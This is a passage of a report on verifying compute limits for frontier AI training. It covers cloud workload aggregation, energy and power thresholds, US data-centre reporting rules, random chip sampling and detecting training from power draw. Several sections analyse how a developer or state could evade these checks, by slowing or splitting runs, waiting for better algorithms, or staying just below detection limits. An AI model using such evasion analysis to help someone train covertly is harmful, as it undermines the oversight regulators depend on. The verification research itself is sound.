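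Memory has an advantage over the computing rate as a threshold because training a model more slowly doesn't reduce the memory it needs. At 18 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 71 billion parameters. A developer with one unregistered cluster who wanted to train a larger model would have to settle for a smaller one, connect several clusters, or keep moving data in and out of slower memory.

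### Adding up a cloud customer's workloads

A cloud provider already has most of the information that an outside observer lacks. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using that information to catch customers who split a training run into pieces that each stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist compare such splitting to breaking up a large bank transfer to avoid a report.

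The provider first sorts each workload by its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers. A workload that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, because a training run can be split into several workloads. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

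The provider then looks at every period between the start of the customer's first workload and the end of the last. It adds up the compute used by successive workloads that might be training and divides the total by their combined duration. If either the total or the average rate is too high, the customer is due for inspection. The same test applies to workloads that run at the same time and exchange enough data to be parts of one run.

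The legal threshold determines the limit on the total. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on the rate so low that nobody could train a frontier model in less than three to four years. If training a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the table above gives a limit of 0.8 to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The rate limit flags customers above this rate early, and the limit on the total flags slower customers when they reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes them at least three years. This is a better design than a rate limit alone, which would never flag the slower customers.

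The method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- They can record the size, speed and network traffic of each workload without reading the customer's data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They share information about large workloads with each other or with a regulator.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months.

According to Seferis and Fist, providers already collect most of the technical data and identify their customers. They say report sharing is only partly in place, and they expect the main difficulty to be political, because governments would have to agree on a common system.

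The assumption about the number of providers is weaker for slow runs. Very few companies can offer 100,000 connected chips, but many more can offer the 2,700 H100s that would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three years. A reporting system limited to the ten largest providers could miss a slow run. The method also doesn't apply to a company or government that trains on its own chips, as a state evading a treaty probably would.

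A low rate limit also produces more false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections, arguing that only a few companies can pay for frontier training. But the 368 B200s that Thomson Reuters used have a theoretical capacity of about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly equal to the four-year limit. Customers of that size are common enough that inspectors would need a quick way to clear them.

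### Whether three to four years is long enough

Seferis and Fist call a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because the frontier will have moved on and governments will have had time to react. But a developer can shorten the delay by waiting for better algorithms before it starts training. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a developer facing a three-year run finishes soonest by waiting 13 months and then training for 11. After two years, it has a model equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the limit stretches the run to four years, waiting and then training takes two years and three months in total.

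Neither test would catch this developer if the thresholds stayed the same. It never exceeds the permitted rate, and its later run needs only 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the 10²⁶ limit on the total. Seferis and Fist recognise that algorithmic progress weakens fixed thresholds and want experts to revise them regularly. If regulators cut both limits to a third each year, the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

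The quantity being limited affects how quickly the limit weakens. Suppose a regulator sets three limits, each of which would make a 10²⁶ FLOP run take three years if it started today. The next table shows how soon a developer who waits could have an equivalent model, using the earlier estimates that chips become 1.4x as energy-efficient and 1.6x as fast each year.

| What the rule limits | What improves while the developer waits | Time until the model is ready |
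|---|---|---|
| Computing rate | Algorithms | 24 months |
| Facility power | Algorithms and energy efficiency | 21 months |
| Number of chips | Algorithms and speed per chip | 19 to 20 months |

A limit in FLOP/s lasts longest because better chips don't loosen it. But the three limits differ by only a few months, and all of them lose at least a year of the intended delay. If a treaty slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5x a year, as Rahman assumes, the FLOP/s limit would still delay the developer for 35 of the 36 months.

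Regulators would therefore have to lower a rate limit as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This could conflict with the way the EU uses its threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as those models use more compute. A threshold meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall instead, so a regulator worried about slow runs needs a separate, lower threshold for them.

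## Setting an energy limit and the period it covers

Slowing a training run down barely changes its total energy use, so a limit in gigawatt-hours seems a natural replacement for one in megawatts. An energy limit needs an accounting window, the period over which the regulator adds up a site's energy use before comparing the total with the limit. Without a window, every data centre would eventually exceed the limit. But a developer who trains for longer than the window can stay within the limit and still finish a prohibited run.

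### An energy limit is a limit on average power

On the H100 assumptions used so far (40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and an average of 1.3 kW per chip), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 9.1 GWh. Suppose a rule allows each site that much energy per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws a steady 1.04 MW just reaches the limit, and one that draws 1 MW never does. For a limit L and a window W, the most power a site can draw indefinitely is

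P = L / W

Spreading the same 9.1 GWh over two years gives 0.52 MW, and over three years 0.35 MW.

Any run that uses more than L within the window must have drawn more than L / W on average, so its peak must also have been above L / W. A peak-power limit set at L / W therefore catches every run that the energy limit catches, and measuring energy instead of power doesn't by itself catch more runs. In the earlier example, a 30 GWh threshold caught a slow 7.5 MW run that a 12 MW threshold missed. But 30 GWh over a year averages 3.4 MW, and a peak limit of 3.4 MW would have caught the same run.

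The main advantage of an energy limit is that it exempts sites that have high capacity but use little of it. A university with a 10 MW cluster that runs at full power for three weeks a year uses 5 GWh, well within the 9.1 GWh limit. A peak power limit of 1.04 MW would cover that cluster all year.

The window has to be longer than the longest run a developer would plausibly accept. Earlier estimates put this at about nine months for a company in a fast-moving market and two years for a state evading a treaty, so a three-year window leaves a safety margin. A regulator who has only annual figures can get the same protection against steady runs by lowering the limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread evenly over three years uses 3.0 GWh a year, so an annual limit just below that would catch it. The lower limit would also cause more false alarms, since a 10 MW site would reach it in 13 days.

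An energy limit also takes a long time to trigger. A site that draws 0.6 MW takes 21 months to use 9.1 GWh, and by then a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is complete. Inspectors should therefore act on projected energy use. After 90 days the site has used only 1.3 GWh, but at that rate it will use 10.5 GWh in two years, which is enough to justify a visit.

### Calendar years, rolling windows and whole runs

Regulators can count energy use by calendar year, over a rolling 12-month window, or over a whole training run. The table applies a 9.1 GWh limit to three runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each of which uses about 18 GWh, or about twice the limit.

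| Run | Calendar year | Rolling 12 months | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW for 76 days from 1 March | Over the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| 10 MW for 76 days from 24 November | Within the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| 1 MW for 761 days | Within the limit | Within the limit | Over the limit |

Calendar-year accounting gives a run that straddles New Year two allowances. A three-year run can touch four calendar years, so an annual limit that has to work for any start date should be a quarter of the run's energy, or 2.3 GWh, not a third. A rolling window removes the New Year problem but requires at least monthly readings, which utilities usually have and an annual survey doesn't. Neither method catches the two-year run at 1 MW.

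Whole-run accounting catches all three runs, but the rule has to define when a run begins and ends. A power meter measures the use of a whole building, which may also host experiments, failed attempts and other customers' work. By the earlier estimate, the language model Beam used about 8 GWh for pretraining and 18 GWh for reinforcement learning. Under a 20 GWh limit, it passes if the rule treats these as two runs and fails if it treats them as one. A developer can also save a model, stop for months and then resume, so the rule has to count the energy used to train the same model before and after a pause. That requires access to the developer's records, which power metering was meant to avoid.

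A verifier could avoid most of this by keeping a running total for each site and resetting it only after an inspector has checked what the site was doing. Because the total wouldn't reset after a fixed period, a run couldn't stay under the limit by going slowly. With a limit of 9.1 GWh, a 10 MW site would need an inspection every 38 days, a 1 MW site about once a year and a 0.1 MW site about once a decade. The drawback is the number of inspections, especially at large sites, where permanent monitoring would be more practical.

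All of these methods count energy one site at a time. A developer with two sites has two allowances, so the regulator also needs to add up the energy of sites that share an owner or a customer.

### How many ordinary sites a limit would include

The data centre counts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite come from a 2023 industry survey by Pilz and Heim, who estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The next table interpolates between these two power levels, assuming that the number of data centres falls by the same proportion each time the power level doubles.

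| Window | Steady power allowed, 10²⁵ FLOP | Data centres above it | Steady power allowed, 10²⁶ FLOP | Data centres above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.04 MW | 1,800–6,100 | 10.4 MW | 330–1,300 |
| 2 years | 0.52 MW | 3,000–9,800 | 5.2 MW | 540–2,100 |
| 3 years | 0.35 MW | 4,000–13,000 | 3.5 MW | 730–2,700 |

These numbers are rough. The survey probably missed some company-owned and Chinese data centres, and it predates three years of construction. But it counts sites by capacity, and a site that rarely runs at full capacity may stay under an energy limit. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) wants to survey every American data centre with at least 1 MW of capacity for computing equipment. It expects 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). This is only a partial check, but it is consistent with a worldwide total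 of a few thousand.

A limit on every electricity customer would cover far more than data centres. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten also list cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock, all of which draw power as steadily as a data centre does. A 0.1 MW computing site draws about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

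An inspector can rule out most of these sites quickly. A Bitcoin mine uses chips that can't train a language model, and a bank's data centre may have no AI chips. If regulators have a list of who owns AI chips, they can apply the energy limit only to sites that have them. Without such a list, inspectors enforcing a two-year limit for 10²⁵ FLOP would have to visit thousands of data centres to find the few with AI chips.

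### Why energy can't separate training from serving users

Even at a site full of AI chips, the energy total doesn't show what the chips were doing. A cluster of 770 H100s at 1.3 kW each uses 8.8 GWh a year whether it trains a model or answers users' questions. A strict limit would therefore restrict AI services as much as training, which is not the purpose of most of these proposals. Exceeding the limit should start an investigation rather than count as a violation.

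The investigation needs a second check to identify the type of work. Training can be recognisable from the rapid rise and fall of its power draw, but only with a much faster meter than an energy limit requires. The detection method of Kimpson and colleagues needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. That is at least 63 million readings a year, compared with one for an energy survey. Regulators who plan to use both checks should install the faster meter from the start, since it also gives the energy total.

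Reinforcement learning complicates the check. The method is designed to detect training in which all the chips work in step, but most of the chips in reinforcement learning generate text, much as they would for a user. A site that only generates attempts at tasks for a model being trained elsewhere could look like an ordinary AI service, so inspectors would have to examine who sent the requests and where the answers went.

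### Converting energy to compute

Using 9.1 GWh for 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to 3.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, including cooling. The true figure depends on the chip, number format, utilisation and overhead. The next table shows how much less energy the same run can use.

| Assumptions | Energy for 10²⁵ FLOP | Steady power over two years |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 1.3 kW | 9.1 GWh | 0.52 MW |
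| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 1.3 kW | 4.6 GWh | 0.26 MW |
| GB300, 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 2.6 kW | 4.0 GWh | 0.23 MW |
| H100, 8-bit, 50% utilisation, 1.0 kW | 2.8 GWh | 0.16 MW |

The number format affects energy use most. Low utilisation lengthens a run more than it raises its energy use, as the Apertus run showed, and a less efficient building can add 17% to the energy used.

A regulator who wants the limit to constrain a capable developer should use the bottom row. But a developer with average methods would reach that limit, 2.8 GWh, after only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the intended amount. The same interpolation as before suggests that 7,000 to 22,000 data centres would exceed the 0.16 MW permitted over a two-year window.

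This conversion is useful for a small site. A site with H100s that used 1 GWh last year can't plausibly have trained a model with more than about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a regulator who cares only about 10²⁵ FLOP can leave it alone. The estimate works because it counts every kilowatt-hour as training. At a large site that also does legitimate work, the verifier has to subtract the energy used for that work, and even a small percentage error can be a very large amount of energy.

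### One per cent of a 100 MW site

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. If inspectors calculate how much energy the operator's declared work should have used, and the result accounts for 99% of the total, the remaining 1% is 8.8 GWh. That is enough for a hidden training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic and the most favourable assumptions in the table, the run could reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

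A 1% discrepancy can easily have an innocent cause. A hot summer, for example, might raise the multiplier for cooling and electrical losses from 1.200 to 1.212, which would increase the site's total power by 1%. At a larger site, the same run would be a smaller share of the load, only 0.1% at 1,000 MW. No inspector could estimate a year of declared work that closely from an energy bill.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how large the uncertainty is when the operator may be dishonest. The verifier's problem fits into one equation:

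total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

With a perfect meter, the verifier knows the left-hand side, the total energy used. The operator declares the number of operations it ran, and the study assumes that this work took place. Everything else on the right-hand side is uncertain, so the same total could fit many amounts of hidden work.

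To measure this uncertainty, the researchers ran the same type of calculation on an NVIDIA A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25. The number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, the data by a factor of 1.9, and the data's location in memory by only 4%. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock speed and voltage, which they expect to add another factor of about 1.5. The chip's power draw with no declared work also varied, from 63 to 96 watts.

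The next table gives the resulting upper bounds on hidden work, as percentages of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The first row is the worst case from earlier, and each later row keeps the advantages of the rows above it.

| What the verifier has | Most hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter and proof of the declared number format | 116% |
| A rerun of the declared work on the verifier's own chips | 34% |
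| Good reason to assume that hidden work resembles two tested language-model calculations | 7.1% |
| Knowledge that the chip was in use the whole time | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a worst case that may not be physically achievable. In the researchers' direct test, hidden work equal to 41% of capacity passed the energy check, so the true value for the first row lies between 41% and 116%.

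Reruns look like the most valuable addition, but they help only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for finding this out, and they estimate that without one the bound stays near 100% even with reruns. When the verifier has every advantage, the bound is 5.9%, and about 70% of that comes from overhead. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could cut the bound to 3.0%.

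At the 100 MW site, a regulator looking for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would learn almost nothing from energy data, even in the best case. The site has about 77,000 H100s, which could do 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at their theoretical peak. If the same percentages applied, a regulator with every advantage in the table couldn't use energy data to rule out a hidden run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With only the meter and the number format, the regulator couldn't rule out one of 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

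The percentages may well differ for a real facility. The study tested single A100s using the chips' built-in sensors, and it doesn't extend the analysis to many chips behind one meter, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among them. An outside meter would also measure losses from cooling and power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty. A verifier might reduce it by analysing moment-to-moment changes in power as well as the total.

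An energy limit is therefore much more useful to a regulator at small sites than at large ones. A full year's energy at a 1 MW site is barely enough for the run of concern. At a 100 MW site, the run would use less energy than the uncertainty in how much legitimate work needs, so the verifier has to check the work itself.

### How fast the limit must fall

A fixed energy limit becomes less strict as chips and algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss both trends but don't estimate how fast either is moving. The next table uses the earlier estimates of 1.4x a year for the energy efficiency of chips and 3x a year for algorithms. For a treaty that slows progress, it uses Rahman's assumption of 1.5x a year for algorithms and applies his 6% annual improvement in chips to energy efficiency.

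| Years from now | Energy for 10²⁵ FLOP | Energy for an equally capable model | Energy for an equally capable model under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 GWh | 9.1 GWh | 9.1 GWh |
| 1 | 6.5 GWh | 2.2 GWh | 5.7 GWh |
| 2 | 4.7 GWh | 0.5 GWh | 3.6 GWh |
| 3 | 3.3 GWh | 0.1 GWh | 2.3 GWh |

The energy limit has to fall by 29% a year to enforce a fixed limit in FLOP, and by 76% a year to keep a certain capability out of reach. After three years of falling by 76%, the limit would allow a steady draw of only 7 kW over a two-year window, less than the maximum of a single server with eight H100s. No energy rule could work at that level, since a small office draws as much. Under the treaty assumptions, the limit would still be 130 kW after three years, which is low but measurable. An energy limit on capability is therefore realistic for several years only if something else slows progress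 in algorithms.

Chips become more efficient over a long window, so a kilowatt-hour in the third year does more training than one in the first. Suppose a site draws 1 MW for three years, using 26 GWh. At today's efficiency, that energy would be enough for 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner replaced the chips each year with ones 1.4x as efficient, it would be enough for 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator should convert each year's energy into FLOP at that year's efficiency and add up the results. It can base the conversion on the site's own chips if it has a list of them, and should otherwise assume the best chips on the market.

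### Energy-reporting rules in the United States

Regulators don't yet have the data to apply such a limit. The EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much energy American data centres use. The best national estimates, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), come from a model based on equipment shipments and typical power use, not from meters. The report projects that data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3% for their share of the country's electricity. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about one 70,000th of those terawatt-hours, so regulators couldn't detect it from national totals.

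The new survey, Form EIA-872, would come closest to what a verifier needs. The EIA proposed it on 27 November 2026 and plans to ask annually about each site's energy consumption and operations, starting in 2027. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra, adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report. That would make it harder for a large site to count as several small ones.

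The 1 MW cut-off almost matches the one-year limit for 10²⁵ FLOP. It is also cheap. By the EIA's estimate, all the responses together would cost $1.2 million a year in staff time, or about nine hours per site. But the survey has several weaknesses as a tool for enforcement:

- It would miss a run at 0.52 MW that lasts two years, unless the site had spare capacity that brought it above 1 MW.
- Each survey covers the previous year, so a run that started in January 2027 would first appear in data collected in 2028.
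- Operators fill in the form themselves, and the proposal mentions no independent meter.
- The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a law that protects confidential statistical data. A safety regulator couldn't look up a single site.

Operators may not have to answer the survey. According to Voltgrid News, the proposal doesn't specify whether it is mandatory, and the public can comment until 26 January 2027. In an earlier letter to the Senate, EIA officials wrote that they planned a mandatory survey once they had evaluated voluntary pilots. The pilots began in March, when EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the region around Washington, DC. The questions cover servers and cooling as well as electricity, so the answers would help a verifier estimate overhead.

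Utilities are a better source of electricity data than operators because they own the meters. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). President Trump signed the act on 3 December 2026, according to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). The act also directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, which has traditionally collected each utility's total sales by type of customer. If the form does the same for data centres, a verifier will learn how much electricity a utility's data centres use in total, but not how much each one uses.

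Federal energy regulators have also approved a register of large electricity users, but 商傳媒 reports that it covers only users of 50 MW or more. A site of that size uses 438 GWh a year, enough for almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10 MW site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 380 days without appearing on the register.

Lawmakers could make these data useful for verification with fairly small changes. Utilities already bill each customer, usually every month. A rule could require them to send a regulator the monthly consumption of every computing site above about 0.3 MW. The regulator would have the figures within weeks and could total them over a rolling window of any length.

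### Sites without a trusted meter

Billing data cover only the electricity that passes through a utility's meter. A site with its own gas turbines or solar panels may buy little from the grid, so inspectors need a meter on every source of power. They can install these meters at a declared site, but in a state that refuses to cooperate, they may have neither the bills nor access to the building.

An energy limit also doesn't help with a site that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations come to need less compute, detection of hidden sites will fail before the other parts of an agreement do. They consider sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but they don't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 if a state is trying to hide them. The 10 MW slow run needs only 7,700 H100s. Its 91 GWh would be far above a two-year limit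 of 9.1 GWh, but if nobody had found the site, there would be no energy reading to compare with the limit.

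## Checking for slow runs by repeated inspection and measurement

A training run that takes 380 days instead of 29 gives a verifier thirteen times as long to find it. In that time an inspector may visit the site, an employee may disclose the run, or a power meter may pick up signs of training. But the slow run uses a thirteenth of the chips and power, so there is less to find on any given day. The method of detection determines which effect is larger.

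### Sampling chips at random

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors check a random sample of a developer's chips. Each chip would run firmware (built-in control software) that copies part of the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. During training, the memory holds some of the model's parameters, so each copy, called a snapshot, is a trace of the run. The firmware would also record a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot so the developer can't swap it for another later.

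For each chip they select, inspectors check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer must then produce records of the training run behind each fingerprint, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. A computer that both sides trust repeats part of the training to check whether it produces the same snapshot, without showing the inspectors the model or the data. Inspectors can detect a prohibited run from a single snapshot.

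The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (M / T)

where

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

The symbols, some of them renamed from the original, are:

- p: the desired probability of catching the run
- M and T: the lengths of the monitoring period and the run, in days
- H: the compute threshold, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP one chip can do in a day
- C: the number of chips the developer owns
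- f: the average number of snapshots per chip per day

H / (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could reach the threshold in time. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The last factor is the chance that the chip logged at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. For a 30-day period at one snapshot every ten days, that chance is 95%.

One row of Shavit's table covers a hypothetical language model with 280 billion parameters and a training compute of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the H100's theoretical peak, 314 chips could train it in a year. To have a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need these samples:

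| Chips the developer owns | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

In each case inspectors check slightly less than 1% of the chips a year. Their job is easier because real chips don't reach their peak rate. At 40% utilisation the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 inspections would be enough for a developer with 100,000 chips. But inspectors can't prove anything with snapshots from before the run passed the threshold, so the guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice H. A regulator who wants to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore set H to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the formula.

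### Why stretching the run barely helps

Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to detect the run, but it also gives inspectors time for more inspections. Shavit calculates that slowing a run this way lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long.

Suppose a country has a million registered H100s, and inspectors check 22 of them every 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips uses a tenth of the country's H100s for one 29-day round. The slow run uses 0.77% of them for 13 rounds, during which the inspectors check 286 chips. In both cases, the inspectors can expect to pick about 2.2 chips that took part. If every chip in the run has logged a snapshot, the chance of picking at least one is 90% for the fast run and 89% for the slow one.

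Inspectors also have a better chance of stopping the slow run before it finishes. After six rounds, they have a 64% chance of having caught it, and more than half the training is still to do. This assumes the legal threshold is low enough for the run to have passed it by then. The fast run is over after one round, so an inspection would often come too late.

Shavit's result covers developers who would otherwise use up to 20% of their chips. By the same calculation, a developer who would otherwise use half could lower the chance of detection from 90% to about 82% by making the run take 13 times as long. Slowing the run still doesn't help the developer much, but inspectors should take a somewhat larger sample.

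The scheme depends on several conditions that don't yet hold. Inspectors need a complete register of chips, because they can't sample a chip they don't know about. The chips need firmware that logs snapshots and can't be replaced without approval, and any tampering by owners must leave physical traces. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit knows of no simple way to tell training from other heavy computation on these chips, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Verifying the training records is an open research problem.

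If these problems were solved, the number of inspections would be manageable. Shavit considers a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP that could be anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching it would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would double the number of inspections if each chip were as fast as Shavit assumes.

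### A general test for other methods

The following test, which is original to this report, extends the comparison to other methods of detection. Suppose the chance of discovery per month depends on facility power P as

chance per month = k × P^b

Here k reflects how hard the verifier looks, and b describes how much easier large sites are to find than small ones. A run that needs a fixed amount of energy E lasts for E / P, so its total exposure is

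exposure = k × E × P^(b−1)

The probability of discovery over the whole run is 1 − e^(−exposure). If b is below 1, slowing down increases the exposure, because the extra time outweighs the smaller size. If b is exactly 1, slowing down makes no difference, and b is nearly 1 for Shavit's sampling. Slowing down helps the developer only if b is above 1.

The table applies this to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, assuming the verifier has a 50% chance of finding the 130 MW version.

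| Power | Duration | Discovered if b = 0.5 | Discovered if b = 1 | Discovered if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW | 29 days | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65 MW | 58 days | 62% | 50% | 29% |
| 10 MW | 380 days | 92% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 MW | 2.1 years | 97% | 50% | 3% |

Nobody has measured b, but the counts of data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten cite allow a rough estimate for one kind of search. Suppose inspectors visit a fixed number of data centres each month, chosen at random from all those at least as large as the site they are looking for. By those counts, reducing the site's power a hundredfold, from 10 MW to 0.1 MW, gives inspectors 20 to 30 times as many data centres to choose from, which implies a b of about 0.7. At this value, running at 10 MW instead of 130 MW roughly doubles the developer's exposure.

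The estimate assumes the site is on a list of known data centres. If it is disguised as something else, inspectors have to search all electricity customers of its size. A few thousand customers might draw a steady 10 MW, but millions draw about 0.1 MW. If the number of customers to search grows a thousandfold when power falls a hundredfold, b is 1.5 and slowing down helps the developer. A register of data centres therefore makes small sites much harder to hide, even before anyone inspects them.

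A sharp detection limit is the extreme case, where the chance of discovery drops to zero just below the limit, as if b were infinite there. Satellite surveillance may have a nearly sharp limit at around 10 MW. A developer who cuts power from 11 MW to 9 MW would then escape the satellites, and slowing down further would give no more protection from them. If the verifier also uses methods with a b below 1, slowing down further would raise the total risk of discovery. An evader is then safest just below the limit, so inspectors should concentrate on sites of that size.

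### Whistleblowers and short-notice inspections

According to Rahman, someone evading a treaty has reasons both to finish quickly and to go slowly. Whistleblower programmes, inspections and intelligence work are more effective against longer operations. But for the same amount of training, a faster operation is more visible because it has more hardware, more sites and higher costs. Rahman doesn't estimate which effect is stronger.

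The risk of a leak depends on how many people know about the project. A site with 13 times as many chips probably doesn't need 13 times as many guards, technicians and managers. If staff numbers grow with the square root of power, b is 0.5, and the slow run is 3.6 times as exposed to leaks as the fast one. But a run split among many small sites needs people at every site to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman expects the number of potential informants to grow in proportion to the number of sites, which makes b about 1.

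However, some people are more likely to talk than others. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how loyal the accomplices are as well as how many there are, and that the success of inspectors' interviews depends on how well staff can lie. A government can choose a team of 20 more carefully than a team of 200. If each member of a small team is much less likely to talk, b could exceed 1 for leaks too.

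The length of a run can greatly affect its chance of exposure, even when leaks are fairly infrequent. If a secret site has a 20% chance of exposure each year, a 29-day run has a 2% chance of exposure, a 380-day run 21% and a two-year run 36%. Fear of exposure might persuade a developer to stop after six months, but a 10 MW site would have reached about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then.

Rahman wants to encourage more leaks with a programme like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The programme needs no new hardware, so it could start immediately. Rahman rates it highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach people inside a government project. Scher and Thiergart also count spies and accidental leaks among the human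 sources that could reveal a secret project, neither of which requires an insider to come forward.

Short-notice inspections depend less on insiders, and Rahman rates them as moderately effective against both groups. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors who chose at random among the roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW would have less than a 4% chance of visiting a particular one in 380 days. They would need far more visits or good information about where to go. One successful visit to a distributed run could lead them to the other sites. But some training methods allow a run to continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

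### Recognising training from a site's power draw

A verifier can check a site that has a trusted meter without waiting for a visit. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a facility meter could detect the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training. They simulated a data centre's load and the meter's readings, then split the readings into five-minute windows.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore easily misses such runs. In the simulations, it caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. The researchers' method instead divides each window into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes gradually from one piece to the next. Such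 a signal suggests training, because AI services for users make the power draw fluctuate without a persistent rhythm. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the run, this method caught every run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift.

These rates allow false alarms in 1% of windows. A day has 288 windows, so a site without a large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. They compare each one with 5,000 simulated windows from such sites and turn the result into a number that is above 1 if the window looks suspicious and below 1 otherwise. They multiply these numbers through the day and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of a false alarm at a site below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at sites without a large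 training run, the method raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

Combining windows matters most when the operator tries to hide the run. In the hardest case tested, the method caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest, because their windows looked hardly more suspicious than those of an innocent site, so each one added little information. However, in a small experiment, hiding this well took 93% more computation to reach the same result, which would nearly double the length of a run at fixed power.

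A day of measurement is usually enough to detect a training run, so a permanent meter catches fast and slow runs about equally well. Slow runs are more likely to be caught when the verifier has too few meters to cover every site. If the verifier rotates one portable meter through 100 sites, leaving it at each for a day, a 29-day run has a 29% chance of being measured, while a 380-day run is measured three or four times.

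The slow run must also be a large enough part of the site's load. The method worked in simulations where the main training run accounted for as little as 20% of the AI load. A 10 MW run at a 50 MW site would be at the edge of that range, and a 1 MW run at a 100 MW site would be far outside it.

All of these rates come from synthetic data. The simulated training load is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked it in detail against facility-scale records, because data centre operators keep those private. The simulated AI services have weaker support, because the researchers built them themselves and haven't compared them with measurements. This particularly affects the false alarms, since both servers that process large batches of requests and the chips' power management can produce a rhythm similar to training. A verifier would have to set the alarm level using readings taken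 at the actual site when it was known not to be training.

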